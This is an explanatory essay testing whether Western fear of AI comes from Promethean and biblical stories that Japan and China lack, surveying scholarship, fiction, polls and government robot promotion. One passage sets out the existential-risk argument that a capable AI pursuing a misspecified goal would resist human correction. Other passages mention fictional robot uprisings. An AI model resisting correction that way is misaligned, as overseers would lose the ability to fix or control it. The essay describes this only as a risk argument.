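# Does Western fear of AI come from Promethean and Judeo-Christian stories that East Asia lacks?

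## The claim and its account of Western fear

A popular explanation of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI), which this report calls the cultural claim, is that inherited religion and stories make Westerners fear AI, and that the absence of these traditions leaves East Asians at ease with it. On this account, Westerners expect a thinking machine to turn on its makers because they grew up with Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Bible, while East Asians expect a helper because they grew up with Shinto, Buddhist, Confucian or Daoist ideas and friendly cartoon robots. The claim matters because people use it in arguments about policy. If Western worry about AI is a cultural leftover, governments might reasonably discount it.

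"Fear" of AI can mean disliking humanoid robots, feeling nervous about AI products, or believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most extreme form of that last belief concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. For example, a programmer may enjoy working with AI all day and still think it could cause a catastrophe.

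Joi Ito put the claim clearly in 2018, while he directed the MIT Media Lab, in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He contrasted Shinto, which finds spirits in rocks and tools, with "Judeo-Christian monotheists and the Greeks before them", who set humans apart from everything else. (Judeo-Christian is a disputed label that groups Jewish and Christian traditions, but proponents of the claim use it.) He credits much of his case to a Japanese professor, whose name he could not remember, at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s. The professor's Western example was the Luddites, the 19th-century workers who smashed automated looms. But Ito also mentions that the looms were taking their jobs, which is enough to explain the smashing without religion. He also offers, as a guess, a cause that has little to do with doctrine. Slavery on an industrial scale may have left powerful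 Westerners afraid that the people they oppressed would overthrow them, and this may feed the fear of robots.

Eight years later the Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett (2026) used the contrast to help explain why Americans dislike data centres. In a September column, which the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic under a title meaning "Cultural differences give Asia an edge over America in AI", she contrasted Astro Boy, a Japanese cartoon robot who befriends people, with *The Terminator*. She cited Ipsos polling in which 33% of Americans and 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI. Tett mentions Shinto, but she blames Western fear on film and television rather than scripture, and she gives more weight to public policy, such as training workers to use AI, than to culture.

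So the claim comes in a strong version, where religion does the work, and a weaker one, where a few decades of popular entertainment do. The strong version needs four steps:

1. The West has an old and fairly consistent tradition that condemns the making of artificial minds.
2. That tradition shapes the stories people now read and watch about robots and AI.
3. Those stories shape what the public feels.
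4. That feeling, rather than anything people have learned about the technology, drives worry about AI.

Each step of the claim needs its own evidence. Whether the old tradition exists and whether today's stories descend from it are questions about the stories themselves, but only experiments and polls can show how stories affect people's feelings. Tett's version could hold without the old tradition, though it would then no longer be a claim about Prometheus.

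### Prometheus, the Golem and Frankenstein

A Promethean story is a tale in which a human takes a power reserved for gods or nature, usually by making life, and is punished for it. The label fits Prometheus himself poorly. He is a Titan, not a human, and in the Greek poet Hesiod's version he steals fire from Zeus and gives it to people. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. Later writers also had Prometheus shape the first humans from clay, but his punishment is for stealing fire. The nearest thing to a dangerous artificial being in the myth is Pandora, who brings evils into the world. She is made by a god, the smith Hephaestus, who moulds her from earth on the orders of Zeus, and Zeus intends her to do harm.

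The Golem of Jewish legend is a figure of clay or earth that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. In the Talmud's short version, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who finds that the man cannot speak and tells him to return to dust. Nobody punishes Rava. In the famous later legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to protect the city's Jews. In one popular telling, he fails to supervise it properly, forgetting to deactivate it before the Sabbath, and it runs wild.

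Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, is harder to interpret. Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it on the night it wakes. It learns to speak and read, meets disgust almost everywhere, and kills people Victor loves. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees blames Victor's neglect, writing that he made a monster "by failing to care humanely for his offspring". The text also supports the reading that he was wrong to create life at all. Victor warns his listener against dangerous knowledge, and in her introduction to the 1831 edition Shelley called it frightful for any human to imitate the Creator's work.

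People who learn from these tales that nobody should make minds will want work on AI to stop, but those who learn that makers must look after what they make will ask for testing, supervision and a reliable off switch. Many AI safety researchers ask for something close to this.

Outright condemnation is easier to find in the Middle Ages. In legend, the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste built a bronze head that could answer any question, and the tales end in mishap and the head's destruction. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) treats these tales as warnings against "Promethean hubris". But the same history includes many artificial servants on good terms with their owners. In the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, intelligent maidens of gold attend Hephaestus. Talos, a bronze giant whom Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal call the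 first "killer robot" in *The automaton chronicles* (2018), protected Crete by patrolling the island and throwing boulders at invaders. Intelligent machines first returned to the Latin Christian imagination as loyal retainers, such as copper knights who guarded secret gateways.

Monotheism is also a poor predictor of which cultures fear intelligent machines. Rees gives the more careful form of the religious argument, in which monotheistic traditions place humans uniquely above the rest of creation, so a machine that shows signs of intelligence threatens human status. Yet her own history includes monotheist courts that showed off their automata. Christian Byzantium had a throne with singing birds and roaring lions, and the caliph of Baghdad sent Charlemagne a water clock with moving knights around 807. Western Europeans had meanwhile lost the craft for perhaps a thousand years, according to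 the Royal Society. They associated it with foreigners, whose machines they regarded with both wonder and suspicion, so some of the old Western unease may have been about the East rather than about machines.

A line of descent nevertheless runs from *Frankenstein* to modern film. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov named this pattern the "Frankenstein complex". Its best-known descendant is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. British news media routinely illustrate articles on AI safety with the film's robot.

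But causes that are not specific to cultures shaped by the Bible could have produced much the same stories. An openDemocracy essay, *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, connects *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) with the arrival of automation in England during the Industrial Revolution, when people had new reason to feel that machines were taking control from them. The Royal Society points out that stories need conflict, so a perfect world makes a boring plot. It also says that studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes, which is why there are six *Terminator* films.

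### What scholars found in the stories

Much of the recent research on these stories comes from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Its AI Narratives project, run jointly with the Royal Society, brought more than 150 people to four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. They included AI researchers, historians, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. The project covered the English-speaking West, particularly Britain, and the participants found that narratives there tend towards extremes, both wildly hopeful and melodramatically bleak. One analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI.

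Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. They argue that whether people see a prospect as hopeful or frightening depends on how much control they believe they have over the AI.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
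| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Only the fear of uprising looks much like the stories of Prometheus or Frankenstein. People can fear losing a job or a friend to a machine without any story about angering a god. The pairing also poses a problem for the cultural claim, because the same body of work contains reasons for Westerners to want AI.

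A sample like this can show the range of ideas in circulation, but not how common each one is, unless the researchers chose the works by a rule that makes them representative. It also gives an obscure story the same weight as a film that hundreds of millions of people saw. A list of themes doesn't show where they came from, since a plot about an uprising might draw on Genesis, slavery or the success of a recent film. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to select Western and East Asian works by the same rule, weight them by audience and count how often each theme appears.

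The successor project, Global AI Narratives, partly filled the gap by holding regional workshops outside Britain and North America, to bring in traditions that the earlier work had left out. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* page lists Dihal as director, a plan for ten workshops, and a grant of $229,960 running from December 2018 to July 2021. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, DeepMind's ethics unit and the Leverhulme Trust also funded the project, which ended in 2022 and led to *Imagining AI*, a book of 25 chapters that Cave and Dihal edited. The book is a collection of case studies, so it can't establish how common any kind of story is, but it does undercut the idea of a single Western story. For example, Ho and Hoang (2024), in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, a review of the book, single out its chapter on *Ranxerox*,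 an Italian comic whose android hero embodies a left-wing protest movement of 1977.

### Religion behind the hopes

Two scholars have argued in the most detail that Western religion shaped ideas about AI, and both of their accounts explain enthusiasm for AI at least as well as fear of it.

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western technological ambition through a thousand years of Christian thought. He identified two early motives, the conviction that the apocalypse was near and the belief that growing knowledge could help recover what humanity lost in Eden. He applied the idea to atomic weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. Advocates of AI, he wrote, promised "machine-based immortality and resurrection". If Noble is right, a Christian inheritance should make people keen to build these technologies.

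In apocalyptic religion, believers expect the present world to end soon and a transformed one to begin. Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics, as he describes in *Apocalyptic AI*: alienation within this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their books, people are alienated by their bodies, which learn slowly, forget and die. Moravec and Kurzweil predict that machine intelligence will soon surpass ours, that people will copy their minds into computers and live forever, and that the dead may return as simulations. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) notes that almost all of these popular robotics authors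 reject God while borrowing the themes of salvation. He also says that the religious themes matter whether or not the predictions are accurate.

Geraci believes that religion affects how a society receives robots, and he contrasts the West with Japan on this point, so his view partly supports the cultural claim. But the apocalypse in his account is good for those who reach the new world, and the writers he studies look forward to it. Among his examples, the stories in which things go wrong come mostly from novelists such as Charles Stross, who need conflict for their plots.

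A more basic objection to this kind of history is that religious or mythical language is weak evidence of a religious or mythical cause. In a Metanexus review of *The Religion of Technology*, the critic suspected that Noble had the order backwards. On this view, people already wanted better tools, and in a Christian society they justified the wish in Christian terms, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. Fear could work the same way, since someone who worries about AI for other reasons might still invoke Frankenstein because everybody recognises the name.

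### The charge of secular religion

Some critics go further and use the religious resemblance to argue against the belief that AI poses an existential risk. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) denied that software will "spring to life and decide to murder the human race", as it does in films. According to a recent summary of the essay, Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he traces the fear to Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator, and considers it a category error because AI is mathematics and code, has no evolutionary drive to survive and therefore wants nothing. The summary also reports his view that the AI safety movement has become an apocalyptic cult. Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Andreessen published a manifesto a few months after the essay, again urging readers to get past "the myth of Prometheus".

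Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a related charge from a quite different political position. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a set of overlapping movements that runs from transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, links to an article in which Torres calls longtermism a "disturbing secular religion". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, the bundle resembles religion in having both a utopia and an apocalypse: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, could solve all our problems if it has the right values and is a grave danger if it does not. Their criticism also covers the people racing to build such systems, so Andreessen could not borrow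 the argument without accepting its conclusion that a quasi-religious promise of utopia drives that work too.

In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot breaks apocalyptic scenarios into stages that include a prophecy, a period of tribulation, a climax where survival is at stake, and an intervention. Warnings about AI often follow that outline, but a competent warning about a pandemic would too, since it would forecast an outbreak, describe the hardship, explain how bad it could get and recommend a vaccine programme. The outline fits both true and false warnings, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

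In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative, given how loosely the beliefs connect. The usual argument for existential risk also answers Andreessen directly, because it does not require machines to be alive. The argument is that developers cannot fully specify what they want, that a capable system may end up pursuing something else, and that it would then have reason to stop people from correcting it, because correction would interfere with its goal. A chess program defends its king even though it is not alive and has no survival instinct. One can reject any of these premises, but citing Mary Shelley does not refute them.

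### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is treating the source of a belief as proof that the belief is false. Atomic weapons, which Noble discusses under the heading of Armageddon, are a good example. People did describe the bomb in biblical language, but it could still destroy a city.

Origins are still relevant, in a narrower way. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about AI except that some group of people thinks it could be catastrophic. How far their belief should move the outsider depends on a ratio:

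P(they believe it, if the danger is real) ÷ P(they believe it, if the danger is not real)

Suppose the outsider starts at a 10% chance of real danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the group would be alarmed 60% of the time when danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If upbringing alone fixes the belief, the group would be equally alarmed either way, so the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 10%. Even if the cultural claim were completely right, it would therefore show only that Western alarm, taken by itself, is not evidence about the danger. It would not show that the danger is unreal, and it would not affect any separate argument or experiment.

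Discounting a view because of where it came from makes most sense when the people who hold it have no reasons that someone else could check. It is fair to ask where public opinion about AI comes from, since most people know little of the technical detail and, as the Royal Society observed, form their expectations from the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. It may also be fair to ask this of an expert who estimates the probability of doom by feel. The question matters much less for an argument with stated premises, because a reader can test those without knowing which stories influenced the author.

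If Western alarm about AI is uninformative because it comes from Genesis and *Frankenstein*, then Western optimism is equally uninformative when it comes from the hope of salvation that Geraci found in Kurzweil. Calm absorbed from Shinto or Astro Boy is no better as evidence that AI is safe. It is more useful to check whether people from other cultural traditions reach the same worry by examining the technology, as some Chinese scientists have.

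## Shinto, Buddhism and friendly robots in Japan

The best evidence for the cultural claim comes from Japan. Japanese factories adopted robots early and in large numbers, and several leading Japanese roboticists say that religion helped. They usually mean Shinto and its animism, the view that even things like rocks and tools can have a spirit. Many Japanese people practice both Shinto and Buddhist rites, so proponents of the claim often cite the two religions together.

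Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, made the best-known case for a cultural difference in "Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?" (2004). He argued that Westerners understand themselves by analogy with machines, so a new machine can both fascinate and frighten them by unsettling their idea of what makes humans special. He concluded that the line between natural and artificial matters less in Japan, where "machines do not seem to affect human specificity". The psychologist Linda Blair quotes this passage in *Why are humans scared of robots?* and adds that Westerners fear capable machines because they think humans are superior to everything else.

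Kaplan called his paper a preliminary exploration. He also compared different kinds of evidence, setting features of Japanese culture against Western myths and novels about artificial beings. Since stories usually involve conflict, this method could make the West look more fearful even if both populations were equally afraid.

Naho Kitano, of Waseda University in Tokyo, argues in *‘Rinri’* (2006) that animism and rinri together explain why Japanese people are so positive about robots. Rinri is the ordinary Japanese word for ethics, and Kitano ties it to the way human relationships work in Japan. The roboticist Masahiro Mori went further in *The Buddha in the Robot*, which appeared in English in 1981. He thought that robots have buddha-nature, the potential to become awakened, which many East Asian Buddhists believe all living beings have, and that people owe robots compassion.

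Proponents can also point to the Shinto ceremonies that some factories held for newly installed industrial robots, which Frederik Schodt, an American writer on Japan, reported in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988). Sabanovic (2014) notes that the "Robot Kingdom" label referred both to Japan's lead in industrial robotics and to its apparent readiness to accept robots as companions.

The strongest version of this argument is that a habit of treating objects with respect makes a clever machine seem less threatening, even to people who don't believe a robot has a soul.

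### From spirits to safety

The argument goes from "objects can have spirits" to "robots can have spirits", then to "robots do not threaten human dignity", and finally to "robots are not a threat". Even if this account of Japanese habits is right, the last step doesn't follow, because a thing with a spirit can still be dangerous. A typhoon, for example, would be dangerous even to someone who believed it had a spirit.

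Japanese tradition has plenty of hostile spirits. In medieval stories, old household objects become *tsukumogami*, tools with spirits. In one illustrated tale, people throw out their worn tools during a house cleaning. Angry at being discarded after long service, the tools turn into monsters and kill humans until Buddhist powers subdue them, a plot very close to a robot uprising. In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi also cites an analysis of Japan's earliest records which suggests that people had to pacify the gods during a violent period before they could live peacefully with them.

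The rites are ambiguous too. Japanese drivers often have a new car blessed at a shrine to ask for protection from accidents. A ceremony for a factory robot might likewise express worry about a heavy machine. Such ceremonies were common in the early 1980s but, according to the scholarship Gygi reviews, factories dropped them as robots became more numerous and less exotic. If the ceremonies had come from a settled belief that robots are sacred, they should have become more common as the number of robots grew.

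A doctrine of equality between humans and other beings does not necessarily govern how people behave. Hironori Matsuzaki (2010) writes that Buddhist and Shinto thinkers treat the distinction between the two as temporary, yet people in Japan still dominate nature and technology and justify doing so with unstated human-centred values.

Even complete indifference to whether humans are unique would remove only one kind of fear about AI. Workers could still lose their jobs to robots, and the argument for existential risk would be just as strong.

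Mori's own work fits awkwardly with the claim. In 1970 he proposed what English speakers call the uncanny valley, the idea that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human and suddenly feels creepy. His example was a realistic artificial hand that startles a person who shakes it. In *No Place for Robots* (2020), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson points out that he treated this reaction as universal, although he later called the idea advice to designers rather than a scientific statement. She also found that it mostly preoccupies English-speaking scholars. Her search found only four Japanese articles on it from 1970 to 2000, two by Mori. A proponent of the claim could take that as a sign that Japanese engineers were less troubled by creepy robots, though academics publish far more in English on most subjects.

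### Astro Boy and the problem of picking examples

Like Tett, an article in Philosophy Now contrasts Astro Boy with the Terminator to argue that religion is the underlying cause of the two attitudes.

Osamu Tezuka began the *Astro Boy* comic in 1952. In the story, a scientist loses his young son and builds a robot copy of him. When he realises that the robot will never grow up, he rejects it and sells it to a circus. A kinder scientist rescues the robot, Astro Boy, who goes on to protect people. As in *Frankenstein*, whose influence Japan supposedly escaped, a man makes an artificial being and then abandons it. But in *Astro Boy*, someone else takes responsibility for the creature.

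Robots in *Astro Boy* suffer discrimination, and some of them fight back. In one storyline from the mid-1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight leads a revolt against humans, and Astro Boy takes his side. Tezuka's series *Phoenix* is darker. In the *Future* volume, which he drew in 1967 and 1968, people have let supercomputers govern their cities. Two of the computers quarrel and start a nuclear war that wipes out humanity. Comparing only *Phoenix* and *WALL-E* would make Japan look more afraid of AI than the United States, the reverse of the cultural claim.

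Recent animation is also mixed. Schneider and Yu (2025), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, describe a study by Victor Marquet-Saget of five Japanese animated works, including a 1980 version of *Astro Boy*, *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) and *Pluto* (2023). He found that the works often balance a Frankenstein complex with friendlier AI characters. *Vivy* (2021), another of the five, follows a singing android who tries to prevent a future war in which AIs massacre humans.

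The post-war setting, which has little to do with Shinto, may help explain Astro Boy's popularity. Japan had lost a war to an enemy with nuclear weapons, and Tezuka gave the country a child hero who ran on atomic power and used it to help people. According to Red Circle Authors' *March of the Japanese Robot Writers*, robots have come to Japan's rescue in its books, comics and films ever since the war.

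But this can't be the whole explanation, because the enthusiasm is older. A Tokyo theatre staged Čapek's *R.U.R.* in 1924, and Robertson reports that the play set off a fascination with robots even though its robots destroy humanity. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built Gakutensoku, a gentle mechanical man. Robertson concludes that the dominant view of robots in Japan has been very positive since the 1920s, despite the evil robots in Japanese science fiction. Proponents can fairly cite this history, but it also weakens their account of how stories work, since audiences in Tokyo saw one of the West's bleakest robot stories and became keener on robots.

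A random sample of newspaper articles is better evidence than a pair of famous characters. For *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (2021), De Boer, Jansen and colleagues randomly selected 30 articles about social robots, published between 2009 and 2018, from each of four newspapers. *China Daily* and *The Japan Times* had a more positive tone than *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. The Western papers carried more warnings about society, fairness and safety, while the Asian papers wrote more about economic benefits.

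This is evidence that media coverage differs. But both Asian papers publish in English, partly for foreigners, and *China Daily* belongs to the Chinese state, so neither is a good sample of what ordinary people read. The articles are also about social robots, and a newspaper could print favorable articles about robot receptionists and fearful ones about much more powerful systems.

### Who promotes friendly robots

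In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), Robertson examines who pays for the robots as well as the stories about them. In 2007 the government of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe launched Innovation 25, a plan for a robot-dependent society by 2025. It set aside $26 billion over ten years to promote robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010).

The plan included an illustrated story about the Inobe family, whose name comes from the Japanese pronunciation of "innovation". A married couple live with their children and the husband's or wife's parents, helped by a humanoid housekeeper and other robots. In the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson explains the reasoning she sees behind the story. Japan is ageing, its birth rate is low, its leaders are wary of immigration, and many women do not want to give up a career to look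 after children and elderly relatives. If robots did the housework and care, perhaps women would marry, have more children and work from home. Robertson thinks "renovation" describes the plan better than "innovation", because the robots would preserve a traditional household.

To show what this means for belonging, she cites Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal. In 2010 Paro received its own household register, a document that only Japanese nationals can have, with its inventor listed as the father. The register was a gimmick, but foreign residents who had lived in Japan for decades could not get one. Gygi similarly argues that robots that could replace nurses would reduce the need for the mostly Filipino migrants who do much of the care work.

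Robertson also warns against confusing publicity with daily life. Most humanoid robots are prototypes that people see in showrooms, museums and closely supervised trials. Companies often speed up videos of them, sometimes ten- to thirtyfold. A foreigner who watches these videos may conclude that Japanese people live happily among robots, but most Japanese people rarely encounter one.

In an interview with the anthropologist Daniel White, Robertson said that robots everywhere, not only in Japan, tend to embody the values of the states and companies that fund them. She noted the Department of Defense's large role in American robotics. She also said that roboticists' religions do not seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory.

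The Japanese government went on to promote AI as well. Diletta Fabiani, whose study Schneider and Yu summarise, examined government documents and parliamentary debates from 2021 to 2024 and concluded that the government, not the population, was the main force behind AI adoption. Ministers may have chosen to promote robots partly because voters already liked them. But a cheerful official story about a robot housekeeper is evidence of what ministers wanted and only weak evidence of how the public felt.

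Economics may have mattered as much as religion or propaganda. When Japan had about 70% of the world's robots, Kuniko Miyanaga reported in *Popularity of Robots in Japan* that Japanese sociologists generally attributed this to working conditions. Large manufacturers often promised employment until retirement, so workers were less likely to lose their jobs to a new robot. Miyanaga herself thought that Japan had also actively used its traditions in modernising, which leaves room for culture as part of the explanation.

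### The argument over techno-animism

Techno-animism is the idea that animist habits extend to machines, and scholars apply it mainly to Japan. The Japanese anthropologist Takuji Okuno seems to have used the term as early as 1983, and Anne Allison made it widely known in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), her book on Japanese toys and popular culture. She attributed people's affection for cute characters and gadgets partly to an "animist unconscious" and partly to the companies that profit from it.

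Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok (2013) defended a more philosophical version. They wanted to use Shinto to rethink the sharp Western division between active people and passive objects. They looked at practices and objects that connect humans with other beings, and avoided claims about what Japanese people privately believe. The objection that few Japanese people say robots are alive therefore doesn't apply to their argument.

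Gygi replies that their examples don't fit. One is a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which other scholars had cited as evidence of Japanese attitudes. The robot was Buddhist, not Shinto, and the people responsible for it told a journalist that it was practical because it never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake and worked for free.

Gygi's historical objection is more damaging. Scholars know very little about early Shinto, and the picture of it as a gentle, egalitarian nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who were looking for an original national faith. Before 1945, the state used Shinto to promote emperor worship. Gygi also criticises Robertson for writing in 2010 that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". Her work therefore supports both sides of the debate, because it exposed the politics of friendly robots but also repeated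 a religious explanation that helped to sell them.

Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive in Japan, but he thinks people make them seem so through particular techniques and encounters. His best example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. At a gathering of owners, one AIBO pushed its head through a paper screen. Its owner attributed this to the dog's reckless personality, where an engineer would blame a faulty sensor. Yet owners did not say that AIBO was alive in the ordinary sense. Westerners do something similar when they accuse a car of breaking down on purpose.

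*Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, by the anthropologists White and Katsuno, describes a 2018 service for 109 AIBO robots at a rural Buddhist temple. About fifty people attended while a priest chanted to release the robots' spirits. The service is weaker evidence for techno-animism than it seems. Sony had stopped making and repairing AIBO, and a repair company had asked the priest to help owners part with broken ones, which it then used for spare parts. The company's employees outnumbered the owners at the service. The priest, who enjoyed reading the mathematician Norbert Wiener, insisted that nobody else held a ceremony like his.

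White and Katsuno argue that owners cultivated a sense of AIBO as alive through play and care, and that engineers had designed the robot to encourage this. They do not conclude that the feelings were fake. The priest built on existing memorial services for needles and dolls. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, likewise treats Shinto and Buddhism as vocabularies that people can draw on, rather than a single Japanese worldview.

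Some engineers also explain Japanese robotics by national culture. White and Katsuno's *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022) reports on fieldwork among researchers in *kansei* engineering, which aims to design products around people's feelings. Some of them contrasted Japanese heart with Western rationality. Yet *kansei*, in its modern sense, began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*, and several Japanese companion robots, including AIBO and Pepper, use a model of basic emotions from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. The Waseda roboticist Atsuo Takanishi goes further than most and attributes Japanese robotics to a unique religious view, a historically peaceful nation and even the way Japanese people use their brains. Such statements are much better evidence of how engineers want to present their field than of why people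 buy robots.

### Japan as a Western fantasy

Techno-orientalism is the Western habit of picturing Asia as futuristic, machine-like and alien. David Morley and Kevin Robins developed the idea in the 1990s, after a decade in which Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in cars and electronics and Sony had bought a Hollywood studio. They argued that Japan's success contradicted the older orientalist view of Asia as backward, and that Westerners responded by imagining the Japanese as cold, unfeeling and rather like robots.

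The cultural claim looks like a friendlier version of an older stereotype. Gygi observes that in the 1980s, foreign commentators used the industrial robot as a metaphor for supposedly rule-bound Japanese people. Thirty years later, they used the humanoid robot to portray the same people as friendly animists. The British director Gareth Edwards based his film *The Creator* (2023) on the contrast between East and West, with a technophobic United States bombing an AI-friendly "New Asia". Schneider and Yu group it with earlier techno-orientalist films such as *Blade Runner* (1982).

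Critics also object that the claim is essentialist, meaning that it treats a culture as one fixed thing that explains what all its members think. This makes change hard to explain. For example, if Shinto explains Japan's love of robots, it is unclear why factories stopped blessing them within a few years.

These criticisms show that many people had reasons to repeat the contrast whether or not it was accurate. It gave Western commentators an exotic Japan, Japanese ministers a national brand, and robot companies customers. But a stereotype can be useful to the people who repeat it and still be partly true. If the critics are right about the history, we can still make the more modest claim that Japan has a long and unusually warm public culture around robots, which religious customs may have helped along. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether individual Japanese people feel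 warmer towards robots than Westerners do.

### What Buddhist ethicists worry about

Philosophers who apply Buddhist ethics to AI are a better guide than robot funerals to what Buddhism implies about AI. Two of the fullest accounts come from outside Japan: *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) by the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, and *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) by the American philosopher Peter Hershock.

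The Buddhist doctrine of non-self holds that a person is a changing set of physical and mental processes, with no permanent inner essence. Someone who accepts this has less reason to fear that a thinking machine would take away humans' special status, which is the Western anxiety that Kaplan described. But the doctrine gives no reason to be less afraid of a dangerous machine, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without having a self.

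Hongladarom judges technology by whether it helps to relieve suffering, not only by how well it works. A facial recognition system that identifies everyone correctly could still fail his test, because police could use it to persecute people. This standard places a demanding duty on developers and gives them no reason to be complacent.

Hershock is more worried about craving, which Buddhists regard as a cause of suffering. Companies build systems that learn what people want and supply more of it. This can strengthen the habits that Buddhist practice is meant to weaken, and the danger is greatest when the systems work well. He also doubts that individuals can escape by refusing to use the technology, because once it is widely used it changes relationships for everyone. His concern resembles the fear of alienation that Cave and Dihal found in Western works, though he reaches it from different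 premises.

Buddhist ideas can also add a concern that many Western critics of AI ignore. If a machine could suffer, its makers might do wrong just by creating it, or by treating it badly. Mori's compassion for robots, taken seriously, would mean that people have obligations towards robots as well as feeling comfortable around them.

Neither philosopher makes a robot uprising central to his ethics, so a reader who looks only for that fear might mistake them for optimists. The first Buddhist precept is to avoid killing, and an AI catastrophe could kill billions. A Buddhist who found the technical argument for existential risk convincing would therefore have as much reason as anyone to try to prevent it, though he or she might take some comfort from the teaching that nothing lasts.

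## Philosophy, fiction and scientists' warnings in China

Bing Song gives the fullest version of the cultural claim for China in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation. She draws on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to give three reasons why existential risk from AI has caused "much less panic" in China than in the West.

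Her first reason is that none of these traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. The *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese classic, treats heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a superhuman AI might seem like one more being with greater powers than ours. At a 2020 workshop described in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, Gai Fei, a philosopher at Yunnan University, pointed out that in Daoism humans can become immortals themselves, and that Chinese spirits often help people who treat them well. Gai thinks people who know these stories are therefore less likely to see a superhuman AI as a rival.

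Song's second reason is that Chinese thinkers regard change as normal. The *I Ching* teaches that everything is always changing, and Buddhists hold that nothing lasts. Her third is that all three traditions tell people to improve themselves before they try to fix the world. Many Chinese philosophers therefore blame the danger on human greed and competition, and doubt that people can build moral machines without first becoming better people.

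Like their Japanese counterparts, these ideas could make someone less anxious about humanity's special status, but they give no reason to think AI is safe. Chinese folklore also has hostile spirits. Humanity can't adapt to a change that makes it extinct. And a Confucian who thinks human greed is the problem should worry a great deal about AI built by competing companies.

Song makes concessions that people who cite her usually leave out. She writes that human-centred thinking is still common in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it harder to attribute the public's calm about AI to a philosophy that rejects such thinking. She says respect for nature implies that AI should be "guided and sometimes suppressed". She also reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for elderly parents threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics.

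She also briefly mentions another cause of calm, which is that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machines would become more intelligent than humans. Anyone who holds that view will worry less about superhuman AI, whether or not Daoism has influenced them. The view was also easier to hold in March 2020, when Song's edited volume on AI and Chinese philosophy came out.

The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* counts 17 contributors to that volume, and at least two of them are far from calm. One is Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who has since warned the United Nations about extinction. The other is Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated a long essay by Zhao on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence*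 (2014) popularized the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

Zhao separates near-term problems, such as unemployment, from the prospect of a self-aware machine that surpasses people, who would then no longer control their own future. A common proposal for making such a machine safe is to give it human values. Zhao warns that this could be suicidal, because humans are selfish, greedy and cruel, and a much more powerful being with the same desires would have every reason to compete with us. This is close to Song's third premise, but Zhao draws an alarming conclusion from it.

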